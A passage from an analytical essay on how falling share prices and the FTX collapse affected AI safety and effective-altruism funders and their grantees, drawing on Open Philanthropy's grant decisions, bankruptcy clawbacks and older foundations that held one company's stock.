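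Some grants would become more valuable. Governments writing new rules need people who understand the models, and an adviser who arrives a year later may find the law already passed. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues more broadly that a crash would weaken AI companies politically and briefly give campaigners a chance to win lasting restrictions. It also argues that the safety field is probably not ready, because it is insular and has few people who can build alliances with other civic groups.

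That is nearly the opposite of the warning about an AI winter, but each essay may be right about a different kind of fall. After a stall, politicians could decide that AI was never very dangerous. If prices fell because voters already disliked AI companies, or because investors had lost money on them, politicians would find it easier to act. A funder cannot know beforehand which kind of fall it will face, but policy groups with a year's cash could use the opportunity if it came.

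### If an accident frightens investors

A serious AI accident could increase demand for safety work while lowering the value of AI shares. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* treats this as the most worrying case. It cites the technical evidence in response to the objection about disappointing technology.

Speed would matter more in this case than in the others. Investigators would need staff and computing power within weeks, and governments might settle on a response within months. Suppose a fund has $800 million in AI shares and $200 million in cash, and the shares fall 60%. The fund would still have $520 million, but it would have to sell shares at a low price to spend more than $200 million quickly. New donors and governments might replace some of the lost money later, and AI companies might expand their own safety teams to reassure customers.

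### How the cases combine

The table gives a rough idea of how these possibilities balance, using numbers invented for illustration. "Need" again means how much good a safety dollar does before diminishing returns, and its level before the fall is set to 1.

| Cause of a large fall in AI shares | Chance, given that a fall happens | Need after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 40% | 0.5 |
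| Financing dries up, progress continues | 35% | 1.2 |
| Regulation limits growth | 15% | 0.8 |
| Accident frightens investors | 10% | 2.0 |

The average need after a fall is 0.94, almost the same as before. If the field's money halved, an extra dollar would do about 1.9 times as much good on the logarithmic curve. Nearly all of that increase would come from other donors having less money.

An extra dollar would be worth no more than before only if need halved along with the money. With the numbers in the table, that would require every fall to come from a stall. Even if a stall cut need to a quarter instead of a half, stalls would have to cause about three quarters of all large falls. November is only one short episode, but investors and reporters attributed it to regulation, financing, inflation, tariffs and trouble at Nvidia.

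## What falling Meta and Asana shares did to Open Philanthropy's giving

In 2022 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, lost about half of its available assets, largely because one stock fell. It still gave away more money than in any previous year. For its grantees, the loss meant smaller funding increases, a two-month pause and a higher bar for grants.

Most of the money came from Moskovitz, who was Facebook's third employee and first chief technology officer. He later co-founded Asana, which makes work-management software. Asana was worth $5.5 billion when it listed in September 2020, according to Fortune. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, lost 64% of its value in 2022. Asana lost 82% that year, and about 90% from its November 2021 peak.

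Outsiders don't know how much of the fortune was in each company. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy with Berger, wrote in November 2022 that Meta was a smaller part of the portfolio than some people seemed to assume. He added that public estimates of the couple's wealth were much too low, partly because they left out money already in foundations. Moskovitz then said that Bloomberg's estimate was close, except that it left out about $3 billion in foundation assets, and that Forbes's was only about half of Bloomberg's. By his account, a charity relying on Forbes would have underestimated its main funder's wealth by more than half.

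The size of the loss gives a rough check on Karnofsky's remark. A portfolio with half in Meta, 15% in Asana and the rest in the S&P 500 would have lost about 51% in 2022. Other mixes could have produced a similar loss, but a fortune spread across the whole market would have lost about a fifth.

The foundation's tax returns showed little of this decline. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* shows that its tax year ends on June 30. According to Civic Intelligence, which compiles such filings, the foundation's assets fell 9%, from $4.38 billion in 2021 to $4.00 billion in 2022. In July 2022, Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets had fallen about 40% since December. The foundation held only part of those assets, and the couple may have been adding money to it during the decline.

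### A smaller increase for GiveWell

The first visible effect was on global health. Coefficient Giving (2021), then called Open Philanthropy, had announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2021 and tentatively planned $500 million for each of the next two years. It said it might revise those figures if its assets changed. In July 2022 it set that year's amount at $350 million, which was $50 million more than in 2021 but $150 million less than planned.

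Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, explain why these grants are especially sensitive to share prices. Open Philanthropy scores a grant by comparing each dollar with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In their example, the first $10 million for a bed net charity might score 1,100 and the next $10 million 1,000, because the charity can do much the same work in another region. The first $10 million for malaria research might score 2,000 and the next only 500, because there are too few suitable scientists to hire. If a fall in assets raises the minimum score for funding from 950 to 1,050, the bed net charity loses half its $20 million. The research group gets $10 million in either case.

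The cut would have been deeper if GiveWell had not found so many good grants. Open Philanthropy had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of sufficiently good opportunities that year, but GiveWell was on course to find at least $600 million. Open Philanthropy's model then supported giving between $250 million and $450 million, and it chose the midpoint, $350 million.

GiveWell could not easily replace the missing money. *An update on GiveWell's funding projections* (2022) put its expected income at $500 million to $600 million, against up to $750 million of grants that met its standard. GiveWell expected other donors to give less too, and some of them held technology stocks and cryptocurrency. In response, it planned to raise its own bar for grants from six times the value of cash transfers to about ten times.

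Berger wrote that he felt some responsibility for GiveWell's shortage, because news of the original, tentative plan to give $500 million had led some donors to hold off. Open Philanthropy then gave less than that. Safety donors who give less today because they expect Anthropic's employees to give more could cause the same problem.

A much larger cut followed in 2023, when Open Philanthropy decided to reduce its support for GiveWell's charities to $100 million a year. Share prices were only one reason; Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, also mentions that GiveWell had attracted other large donors and that Open Philanthropy was looking for better value in research and advocacy. By then Open Philanthropy had roughly doubled its bar for health grants, to a score of about 2,000, or a year of healthy life for every $50.

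### The pause and the new bar

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 disrupted funding for longtermist grantees. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of the same fields as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the growth of the effective altruism community. It hoped to end the pause within about a month, but the pause lasted roughly two.

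Open Philanthropy kept making some urgent grants, especially small ones that were clearly good. It also honored its existing promises and funded core grantees that would otherwise have faced serious disruption. New applicants and less established groups had to wait.

During the pause, staff worked out a new funding bar by reviewing old grants. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, describes how they ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a large grant, since its first million dollars might do much more good than its second. Each team's leader ranked that team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists.

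He then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with what Open Philanthropy could afford. Grantmakers could fund anything as good as a tier 4 grant. They could fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate and didn't imply years of further support.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from those 18 months, by value, reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% reached tier 5 or better. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of the share that would have qualified under the new rules. He did not consider the rest bad grants. He expected total longtermist funding to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

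Even with total giving steady, a charity in the bottom 45% could lose its funding. Karnofsky told readers to expect more discontinued grants than usual, though Open Philanthropy would try to give organizations time to plan. Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers, although several grantees said they would be happy to have their own made public. One commenter who works with Charity Entrepreneurship, a charity incubator, said uncertainty about the funding bar made the incubator more hesitant to start organizations that would need Open Philanthropy's longtermist money.

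### How long the money had to last

Karnofsky set the longtermist budget by asking how much spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. The formula is:

yearly spending = starting capital × return ÷ (1 − (1 + return)^−years)

A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, about 5.5% for 50 years, or a little under 5% indefinitely. For a $1 billion fund, the first two rates are $80 million and $55 million a year.

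The formula assumes a steady return, which Meta's shares did not provide. If the $1 billion fund lost half its value at the start and kept spending $80 million a year, it would run out in about eight years instead of 20. At $40 million a year, it could lose half its value and still last 20 years without cutting spending.

Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget was closer to the second case. Karnofsky wrote that the budget would have to roughly double to use up the capital within about 20 years, which implies that it was around 4% of the capital a year even after the fall. He had also estimated the capital cautiously, assuming that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money, when its share until then had been about 30%.

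The health team's rule, suggested by Berger and Favaloro, was instead to spend 8% to 10% of *remaining* assets each year. A fund that follows this rule can't run out of money, but its grants halve when its assets halve, unless it smooths its payouts.

A low spending rate protects grantees from a fall in share prices, but it leaves a lot of money unspent for years. A funder who thinks grants may stop helping within a few years would say Open Philanthropy should already have given away much of that money.

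### Separating share prices from FTX

The falls in Meta and Asana shares came close together, and Open Philanthropy often blamed both for the same decision. Its explanations and the dates make it possible to roughly separate their effects.

| Decision | Role of falling share prices | Role of FTX's collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's 2022 allocation set $150 million below plan | Main cause | None, since it came four months later |
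| Longtermist pause, November 2022 | Contributed | Immediate cause |
| Higher longtermist bar, early 2023 | Contributed | Major cause |
| GiveWell support cut to $100 million a year | Contributed | Indirect, by making longtermist grants more attractive |

The fall in Meta and Asana shares and the collapse of FTX both raised Open Philanthropy's bar for longtermist grants. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend less on these grants because lower share prices left it with less to give. FTX's collapse had the opposite effect, because more good projects lacked a funder and each longtermist dollar could do more.

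Berger roughly estimated the second effect. Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars, and losing it more than halved the expected future funding for global catastrophic risks (the portfolio's later name). On the logarithmic curve, this means an extra dollar there does more than twice as much good as before. Open Philanthropy kept its higher bar but aimed to roughly double its spending on these risks over the next few years, if it could find enough good grants.

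FTX's apparent wealth had also influenced Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's huge commitments made money look plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the grant would not have met Open Philanthropy's bar for funding, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the building.

Berger regretted the damage to other people's reputations more than the grant's failure to meet the later funding bar. He argued that if none of a funder's grants look worse after its expected funding halves, the funder was too cautious before. That is a fair defence of spending in response to expected money, but it works better for a grant that buys a building than for one that hires staff, because a funder can ask a charity to sell a building and use the proceeds elsewhere.

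### Why giving still rose

Open Philanthropy had planned to roughly double its 2021 giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025. Berger (2023) reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the fall in the stock market changed those plans partway through 2022.

| Year | Total giving | Earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $400 million | |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | About $800 million |
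| 2023 | Over $750 million | |
| 2024 | Roughly $700 million or less | |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | About $1.2 billion |

The 2024 figure is an estimate based on Coefficient Giving's statement that its giving grew by more than half in 2025. In 2022 the shortfall was about $150 million, the same amount it had cut from its plan for GiveWell. If the plan had grown in a straight line from 2022 to 2025, it would have totaled $4 billion over the four years, but actual giving was about $3.1 billion. Share prices don't account for all of the $900 million difference, but a funder can increase its grants every year and still give far less than charities had been told to expect.

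Open Philanthropy's giving rose by over 60% in 2022 while its assets halved, so the share of assets it gave away more than tripled. It could do this because that share had started low. A funder that started at 8% and did the same would have given away about 26% of its assets in a year.

A shortage of staff had held back earlier spending too. Longtermist grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but the number of people working on them only doubled. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly and missed opportunities as a result. In 2023 it expanded this work mostly by hiring.

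Meta's recovery was also lucky. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had regained half of its losses, leaving its assets about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Meta's shares were then about 47% above their end-of-2021 price. Part of the difference came from Asana, whose stock was still down almost 80%, and from the well over $1 billion that Open Philanthropy had paid out in grants. Moskovitz had also been gradually selling Meta shares, and he missed the recovery on any he sold near the bottom.

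The next table shows how much the timing of a sale mattered. It starts with $100 of Meta stock at the end of 2021 and ignores tax and dividends.

| What the holder did | End of 2022 | Late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all the Meta stock | $36 | $147 |
| Moved half to the S&P 500 at the end of 2021 | $58 | $129 |
| Moved half to the S&P 500 at the end of 2022 | $36 | $98 |

A holder who sold early would have given up $18 of the eventual gain but had 60% more money at the low point. Selling after the crash locked in the loss and missed much of the rebound. A donor who keeps lab equity now and plans to diversify if things go wrong may get the result in the last row. Keeping everything looks best in this table only because Meta's shares recovered, and many stocks never do.

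Open Philanthropy's experience is therefore encouraging only about funders with a low spending rate, professional staff, some diversified assets and donors who intend to give away nearly everything in their lifetimes. Few newly rich Anthropic employees have all of these. Many will also be choosing their first large grants, so they will have no earlier commitments to honor and less reason to keep a struggling charity open.

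### When a rich donor changes priorities

Grantees of Meta shareholders have also lost support when the stock was doing well. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, who fund their giving from Meta shares, used to support schools, immigration reform and diversity efforts as well as science. Fortune (2025) reported in November that they were shifting most of their philanthropic resources to biomedical research. Meta's stock was then more than 80% above its price at the end of 2021.

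Good Ventures did something similar on a smaller scale in 2024, when its assets were recovering. It stopped funding some kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had supported, and declined to enter new ones such as research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise. Selling Meta shares earlier would not have helped any of these charities, which needed other funders or longer commitments from their existing ones.

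### From Meta to Anthropic

By 2024 Open Philanthropy was less exposed to Meta, but Bloomberg, which put Moskovitz's fortune at $23.8 billion around that time, still listed Meta as his biggest asset. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Bloomberg removed the Meta stake from its estimate in May 2025 because public filings no longer confirmed it. The removal is consistent with continued selling but doesn't prove it.

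Asana has remained a poor investment. The Information reported that its shares fell 24% in one day in March 2025, and a 2026 headline in Fortune's *Asana* described the company as "battered by the AI boom". A stock that AI progress hurts is the reverse of a mission hedge for an AI safety funder. It could still steady the portfolio a little if it tends to fall when Anthropic's value rises.

The Anthropic stake is probably worth far more now than when the couple gave it up. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued it at $500 million. If that figure was based on Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, the stake would have been worth about $4 billion at the listing, before allowing for dilution. If it was based on the valuation of about $60 billion in early 2025, when they transferred the shares, the stake would have been worth about $6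 billion at the listing, even if new shares had halved its percentage of the company. A New York Times article, quoted at length in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), says only that the stake is worth billions.

For comparison, the whole Good Ventures Foundation had $7.94 billion in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. After years of selling Meta shares, the couple may again have a large charitable holding in a single technology company. Moskovitz told the Times that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

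Their giving has risen quickly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that Good Ventures is eager to give faster, and that other donors gave over $200 million of the 2025 total, more than twice what they gave the year before. A reader quotes Moskovitz in *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* as saying that they are "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that by September Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

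GiveWell's allocation fell when share prices fell and has since risen with them. GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving first planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's charities in 2026, partly because Good Ventures had more assets. The $1 billion commitment followed in July. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its total grants to approach or exceed $1 billion this year, compared with $418 million in 2025. If bed nets can absorb extra money more easily than safety research can, much of any future gain from AI shares may also go to GiveWell's charities.

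Faster giving leaves less room to absorb another fall. Bloomberg's estimate and the foundation's 2024 assets total about $32 billion, if Bloomberg's estimate still excluded the foundation. If Good Ventures paid for all of this year's $2 billion in grants, it would spend about 6% of that. The asset figures are two years old and exclude the Anthropic stake, and other donors will pay for part of the $2 billion. But if assets of that size halved again, keeping grants at $2 billion would mean spending more than 12% of them a year, above the 8% to 10% that Berger and Favaloro recommended in 2022.

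## What the collapse of FTX did to its grantees

Open Philanthropy could keep its promises in 2022 because it still had about half its assets. By contrast, the FTX Future Fund, which supported many of the same causes, stopped paying its grantees within days in November 2022, and some later had to return money they had already received.

FTX held customers' money and let them trade digital currencies. Bankman-Fried also controlled the trading firm Alameda Research. The Future Fund belonged to FTX's charitable arm and got most of its money from Bankman-Fried. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year but did not disclose an endowment. Grantees therefore could not judge how many months of promised grants it could cover.

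### What the fund promised and paid

The fund opened in late February 2022, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its only detailed public update, FTX Future Fund (2022). AI received more grants than any other area but only 15% of the money.

| Route | All grants | Amount | AI grants | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
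| Open call for applications | 69 | $26m | 15 | $5m |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73m | 1 | about $4m |

The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars for projects they chose. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours, after checking mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. One of the larger AI grants was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Many others went to students and people changing careers.

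Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's grants totalled $160 million by September 1, but the fund paid some of them in instalments. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites a person familiar with the fund who said it would never pay about $90 million in promised grants. If all of that was part of the $160 million, grantees had received less than half of the total. They may have received a larger share, because the fund kept making grants after September and some of the unpaid money may have been for those. If AI's share of the unpaid money was also 15%, AI projects lost about $14 million.

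### A fortune in one company and its token

Bankman-Fried's wealth peaked at $26 billion, nearly all of it from FTX and Alameda. A leaked balance sheet showed that Alameda had $14.6 billion of assets in June 2022, of which about $5.8 billion was FTT, a digital token that FTX had created. FTT gave its owners discounts on trading fees, and FTX used part of its fee income to buy tokens back, so the token was valuable only while the exchange did well. Alameda could not have sold nearly $6 billion of it at close to the quoted price.

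The balance sheet became public in early November. Binance, a rival exchange, announced it would sell its FTT, the token's price collapsed, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them all because Alameda had been using the money. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The new managers later told the court that FTX had mixed and misused customer deposits for several years, according to Blockworks' *FTX debtors recover $7B, say investigation has been ‘extraordinarily challenging’*. Bankman-Fried had reportedly lost about 95% of his wealth in less than a week (Philosophy News' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants*). A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

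### Grantees who had relied on promises

The fund's team resigned as FTX collapsed. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their statement that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably break many commitments. They offered to help grantees in a personal capacity, but they had no money left to give.

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding, but he found none and left the next day.

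*How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* (Markus) describes a different kind of loss, suffered by the founder of a small technical support group. He had helped about 45 organisations for free and had a Future Fund grant lined up to hire a developer and a director of operations. He was also moving from Amsterdam to Brussels, where he needed a salary from his new organisation to qualify for residency. All of the next year's funding disappeared in a week. The organisation had received nothing from FTX because he had chosen a legal form that took longer to set up, and it had no bank account yet. He came to see the delay as lucky, since he had no money to give back.

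There seems to be no survey of the fund's grantees. Bloomberg News tried to contact every recipient on the fund's website, roughly 200 of them, but the list was out of date and many did not reply. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. One student, guessing from the size of online groups, told her that hundreds of others had received between $10,000 and $50,000.

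A few organisations had turned the fund down. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million after checking the offer, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000. Neither said what had worried it. Ridge Barker, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg News, thought it unreasonable to expect charities to find a fraud that large professional investors had missed.

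### Emergency help

Other funders replaced only part of the money. Nonlinear, a small group in the same community, offered bridge grants of less than $10,000. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees whose money had never arrived and from those who wanted to set aside what they had received. It judged the applications by its usual standards, which it was raising at the time, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them.

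Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. That is less than 1% of the $90 million the Future Fund had promised but not paid, though it excludes separate grants to organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants, also became stricter, and 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would not have met its new standard. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out $12.16 million over 16 months. At that rate, it would have needed about ten years to replace the $90 million.

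Readers of Open Philanthropy's announcement of its pause discussed which projects to rescue. One argued that FTX's support did not prove a project was good, and preferred giving people three months of money to help them move on. Another suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff, who had already assessed the projects, which grants they were most enthusiastic about. Both points are reasonable, and together they favour helping the best of the stranded projects rather than all of them.

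### How a clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, managers collect its remaining property, called the estate, and divide it among the people the company owes. US law also lets them demand the return of some payments the company made before it failed, so it matters to a charity which company sent its grant. 1Day Sooner, a group working on pandemic preparedness, found that one of its grants had come from North Dimension, an FTX company included in the bankruptcy.

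The estate can use several legal claims:

| Claim | How far back | What the estate must show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 90 days, or a year for insiders | The company was insolvent and paid an existing debt, so the recipient did better than other creditors |
| Fraudulent transfer, with intent | Two years, often four under state law | The company meant to cheat or obstruct its creditors |
| Fraudulent transfer, without intent | Two years, often four under state law | The company was insolvent and received too little in return |

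FTX's 90-day preference period began on August 13, 2022. Many grantees worried most about that date, but earlier payments could still be challenged. If a charity received $300,000 in May and spent it all on salaries by November, the payment would fall outside the preference period but within the reach of both kinds of fraudulent transfer claim.

A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it gave FTX something of value in return. A supplier who sold FTX $300,000 of computers could meet that test, but a charity that used the money to train researchers gave FTX little or nothing, though it may have done a lot of good. Federal law protects some ordinary donations from claims that don't require proof of intent to defraud, up to 15% of the donor's yearly income, but only when the donor is a person rather than a company.

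The charity's employees are in a better position, because someone who receives money from the first recipient in good faith, and gives value for it, can generally keep it. The estate would therefore pursue the charity for the $300,000, not the researchers who had worked for their pay.

In February 2023, FTX's new managers asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month. About a dozen recipients, with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, had contacted a lawyer whom Howcroft interviewed. None of those the lawyer had spoken to had received a formal demand by then, and many planned to wait.

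A reader asked Open Philanthropy to insure grantees against these claims, and it declined. Another reader pointed out that insurance might have encouraged the estate to sue, because it could then collect from a rich insurer instead of, for example, a philosophy student with no money.

### What charities paid back

The estate settled most charity claims without going to court. The court's examiner, quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, said the estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits through these settlements. Its lawyers started with the largest donations and decided that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. Even so, many people with grants of less than $50,000 received demand letters.

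One of the largest recipients was Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed projects such as 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the two had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About $22.5 million came from the American charity and $4.2 million from the British one.

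*Habryka's quick takes* drew attention to the American settlement before the court approved it. A commenter worked out from the court papers that the estate had also dropped its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. The 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX failed, and it would have been harder to show that Alameda was already insolvent when they were made. The commenter thought Effective Ventures probably had no workable defence for the 2022 money.

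Effective Ventures had kept its FTX funds separate and unspent. The rest of the settlement money came from donors who had agreed to that use. Their donations protected the charities but could not fund new work. Britain's charity regulator approved of how the British charity handled the crisis, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (2024).

The estate also pursued AI safety groups. In October 2023 it asked a court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. It demanded $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the AI Alignment Forum and a conference venue in Berkeley (Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*). Lightcone said it had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. It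 offered a large part of its remaining cash and assets, and said the estate refused without a counter-offer. BERI, which supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX money in a settlement.

Charities that settled early with the FTX estate probably gave up a claim that might have been worth a lot. *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors* notes that a charity that gives money back may gain a claim on the estate, like the customers and lenders FTX owed. Such a claim looked nearly worthless in 2022, but by early 2024 an FTX lawyer was telling the court that full repayment of customers and creditors was within reach.

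The estate had two years to sue grant recipients. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that the deadline passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. Recipients should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to give it more time. A small charity that kept its grant in the bank as a precaution might have waited two years to spend it.

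### The Anthropic shares FTX had to sell

FTX's most valuable investment turned out to be its stake in Anthropic, which it had bought for $500 million. By early 2024 the stake amounted to about 8% of the company. In March of that year the FTX estate sold two thirds of it for $884 million, valuing Anthropic at about $16.6 billion (Unchained (2024)). The buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and funds managed by Fidelity.

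The estate later sold its last 15 million Anthropic shares at about $30 each, for more than $450 million, according to *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* (Haqshanas). The two sales raised over $1.3 billion. Some later accounts, including *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), give only the $884 million from the first sale.

Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) estimated that the stake could fetch well over $2 billion. That estimate appears to assume that FTX still owned nearly 15% of Anthropic, the share its $500 million would have bought at the $3.4 billion valuation Axios gives. The gap between the estimate and the sale price is therefore weak evidence that the estate's hurry lowered the price.

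Selling in 2024 was costly because Anthropic's valuation later rose. An 8% stake would be worth $120 billion at the listing valuation, but a stake of that size in 2024 would have shrunk by then because the company had issued many new shares. The funding rounds in February and May 2026, the listing and the accompanying private sale would alone have reduced it to about 6.3%.

Counting shares gives a lower and probably better estimate. The estate sold about 44.5 million shares at $30 each. Those shares would have been only 4% of the company by the spring of 2025. If Anthropic's later stock split was ten for one, which would fit its share count at the listing, the estate would have owned 445 million shares if it had kept its stake. At $83 each, they would have been worth about $37 billion, or 2.5% of the company and about 28 times what the estate received.

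The estate sold the shares for over $800 million more than FTX had paid, but missed their later rise in value. It had good reason to sell, because it owed customers fixed sums in dollars. They would have suffered if the shares had fallen, but gained little from a rise beyond what they were owed. An owner without debts could have kept some of the shares. A safety donor who borrows against her stock, or a foundation that has promised more grants than its cash can cover, can face the same pressure to sell.

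### What carries over to lab equity

Grantees could easily have overlooked how much they depended on FTX. Bankman-Fried was the source of all the money a charity received from three different regrantors, even though it seemed to have three supporters. The Future Fund also gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which made its own grants. Charities that expect gifts from dozens of Anthropic employees, each with a separate donor-advised fund, could similarly overlook their dependence on one company.

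In 2022, funders had promised more money than they had paid out, and the same is true now. Kettnaker and the founder of the Altruistic Agency made their plans after a funder had approved specific grants. A charity that hires today because Anthropic's staff have pledged billions has less assurance of funding than those two had, since most of the donors have not chosen recipients. Fast growth adds to the risk because it shortens the time a charity's money will last.

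However, a charity should lose much less when a donor's shares fall than when the donor turns out to be a bankrupt fraud. Suppose a charity has a $1 million grant, of which it has received and spent $400,000. If the donor's shares halve and she halves the remaining payments, the charity loses $300,000. If she turns out to be a bankrupt fraud, it loses the remaining $600,000 and may have to repay the $400,000 it has spent. It may also feel obliged to return stolen money even if no court requires it to. 1Day Sooner left a $350,000 grant unspent partly for that reason.

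A fall in Anthropic's stock does not give anyone a right to recover past gifts made by a donor who can still pay her debts. Gifts from donors who borrow still carry some risk. For example, an employee with $10 million of shares and a $6 million loan who gives away $5 million of the stock would then owe more than she owns. If she goes bankrupt within two years, her creditors could try to recover the gift, which would probably be far too large for the 15% protection. Charities should therefore ask large donors about loans as well as shares.

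Gifts from a company, including Anthropic's match and any grants from its Public Benefit Fund, have no such protection. But to recover the money, the estate would have to show either that Anthropic was insolvent when it gave or that it meant to defraud its creditors. Neither is likely for a listed company that has just raised more than $100 billion.

### The discussion since 2022

People first argued about who should have known about the fraud. In comments under the resignation statement, people who had left Alameda in 2018 described reckless trading and poor control of money. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote that many people had warned him about Bankman-Fried's honesty, though none expected fraud on that scale. He had accepted the money anyway, partly because it left other funders with more to give elsewhere. Another commenter suggested that charities with doubts about a donor should state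 them publicly when they take the grant. Effective Ventures later hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the crimes.

The prospect of Anthropic's listing revived an older argument about sudden wealth. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* was written when a listing still seemed possible for the following year. It recalls that several widely read essays in the spring of 2022 had warned about waste and about applicants who pretended to care in order to get grants. FTX then collapsed, and the essay argues that the community never finished working out how to handle plentiful money.

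One reader replied that things might have gone better if the movement had saved FTX's money for later, as patient philanthropists advise. Another objected that the estate could have clawed back much of the money, especially if it was unspent. That objection is fair for money that came from a fraud, but it does not apply to a donor who sells Anthropic shares and holds the proceeds in bonds.

In other replies, some from 2026, commenters worry more about independence than bankruptcy. One proposes that charities disclose how much of their income comes from people who work at a leading AI company or have much of their wealth in AI shares. The commenter suggests that many charities could also cap that proportion, and that groups whose work might upset such donors could get longer runways or grants with independent protection against non-renewal. The commenter gives campaigns to pause AI development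 as an obvious example of work at risk.

A sceptic in the same discussion saw no need to prepare, arguing that rich donors usually manage their own giving and that the community could adapt if the money ever came. The Future Fund's history is evidence against that approach. It opened in late February and was gone by mid-November, so its grantees had less than nine months to adapt.

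## What happened to older foundations that relied on one company

Many foundations began with a founder's shares in one company and kept them for decades. The table shows how seven charitable funds and donors fared when the share price fell.

| Funder and company | Share of wealth in the company | Fall | Effect on grants | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packard Foundation, Hewlett-Packard | Most | Assets down 63%, 1999–2002 | Budget cut from $616m (2000) to $200m (2003) | Planned to sell half its shares by 2007 |
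| Starr Foundation, AIG | All in 2003, less by 2008 | Assets down 57% in 2008 | Promised to honour existing grants | Sued AIG |
| Monte dei Paschi foundation, the bank of that name | Most | Assets down about 85%, 2000–2012 | From €113m a year (2005–14) to €4m (2015–18) | Sold most of its stake and diversified |
| Northern Rock Foundation, the bank of that name | Nearly all income | Shares became worthless | From £27.3m (2006) to £10m (2008) | Wound down |
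| Ted Turner, AOL Time Warner | Most | Shares down 79%, 2001–02 | UN payments cut from $100m to $50m a year | Sold nearly all his shares in 2003 |
| Woodman donor-advised fund, GoPro | The whole founding gift | Share price down 98%, 2014–25 | Undisclosed | Apparently kept most shares until at least 2019 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, Novo companies | About 80% | Assets down 35% in 2025 | Rose to DKK 11.8bn | Kept control |

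The JEHT Foundation, which funded criminal justice reform, is not in the table because its donors lost their money in Bernard Madoff's fraud. Donors who don't rely on one stock can still lose everything if they give all their money to a dishonest manager.

### Why funders kept their shares

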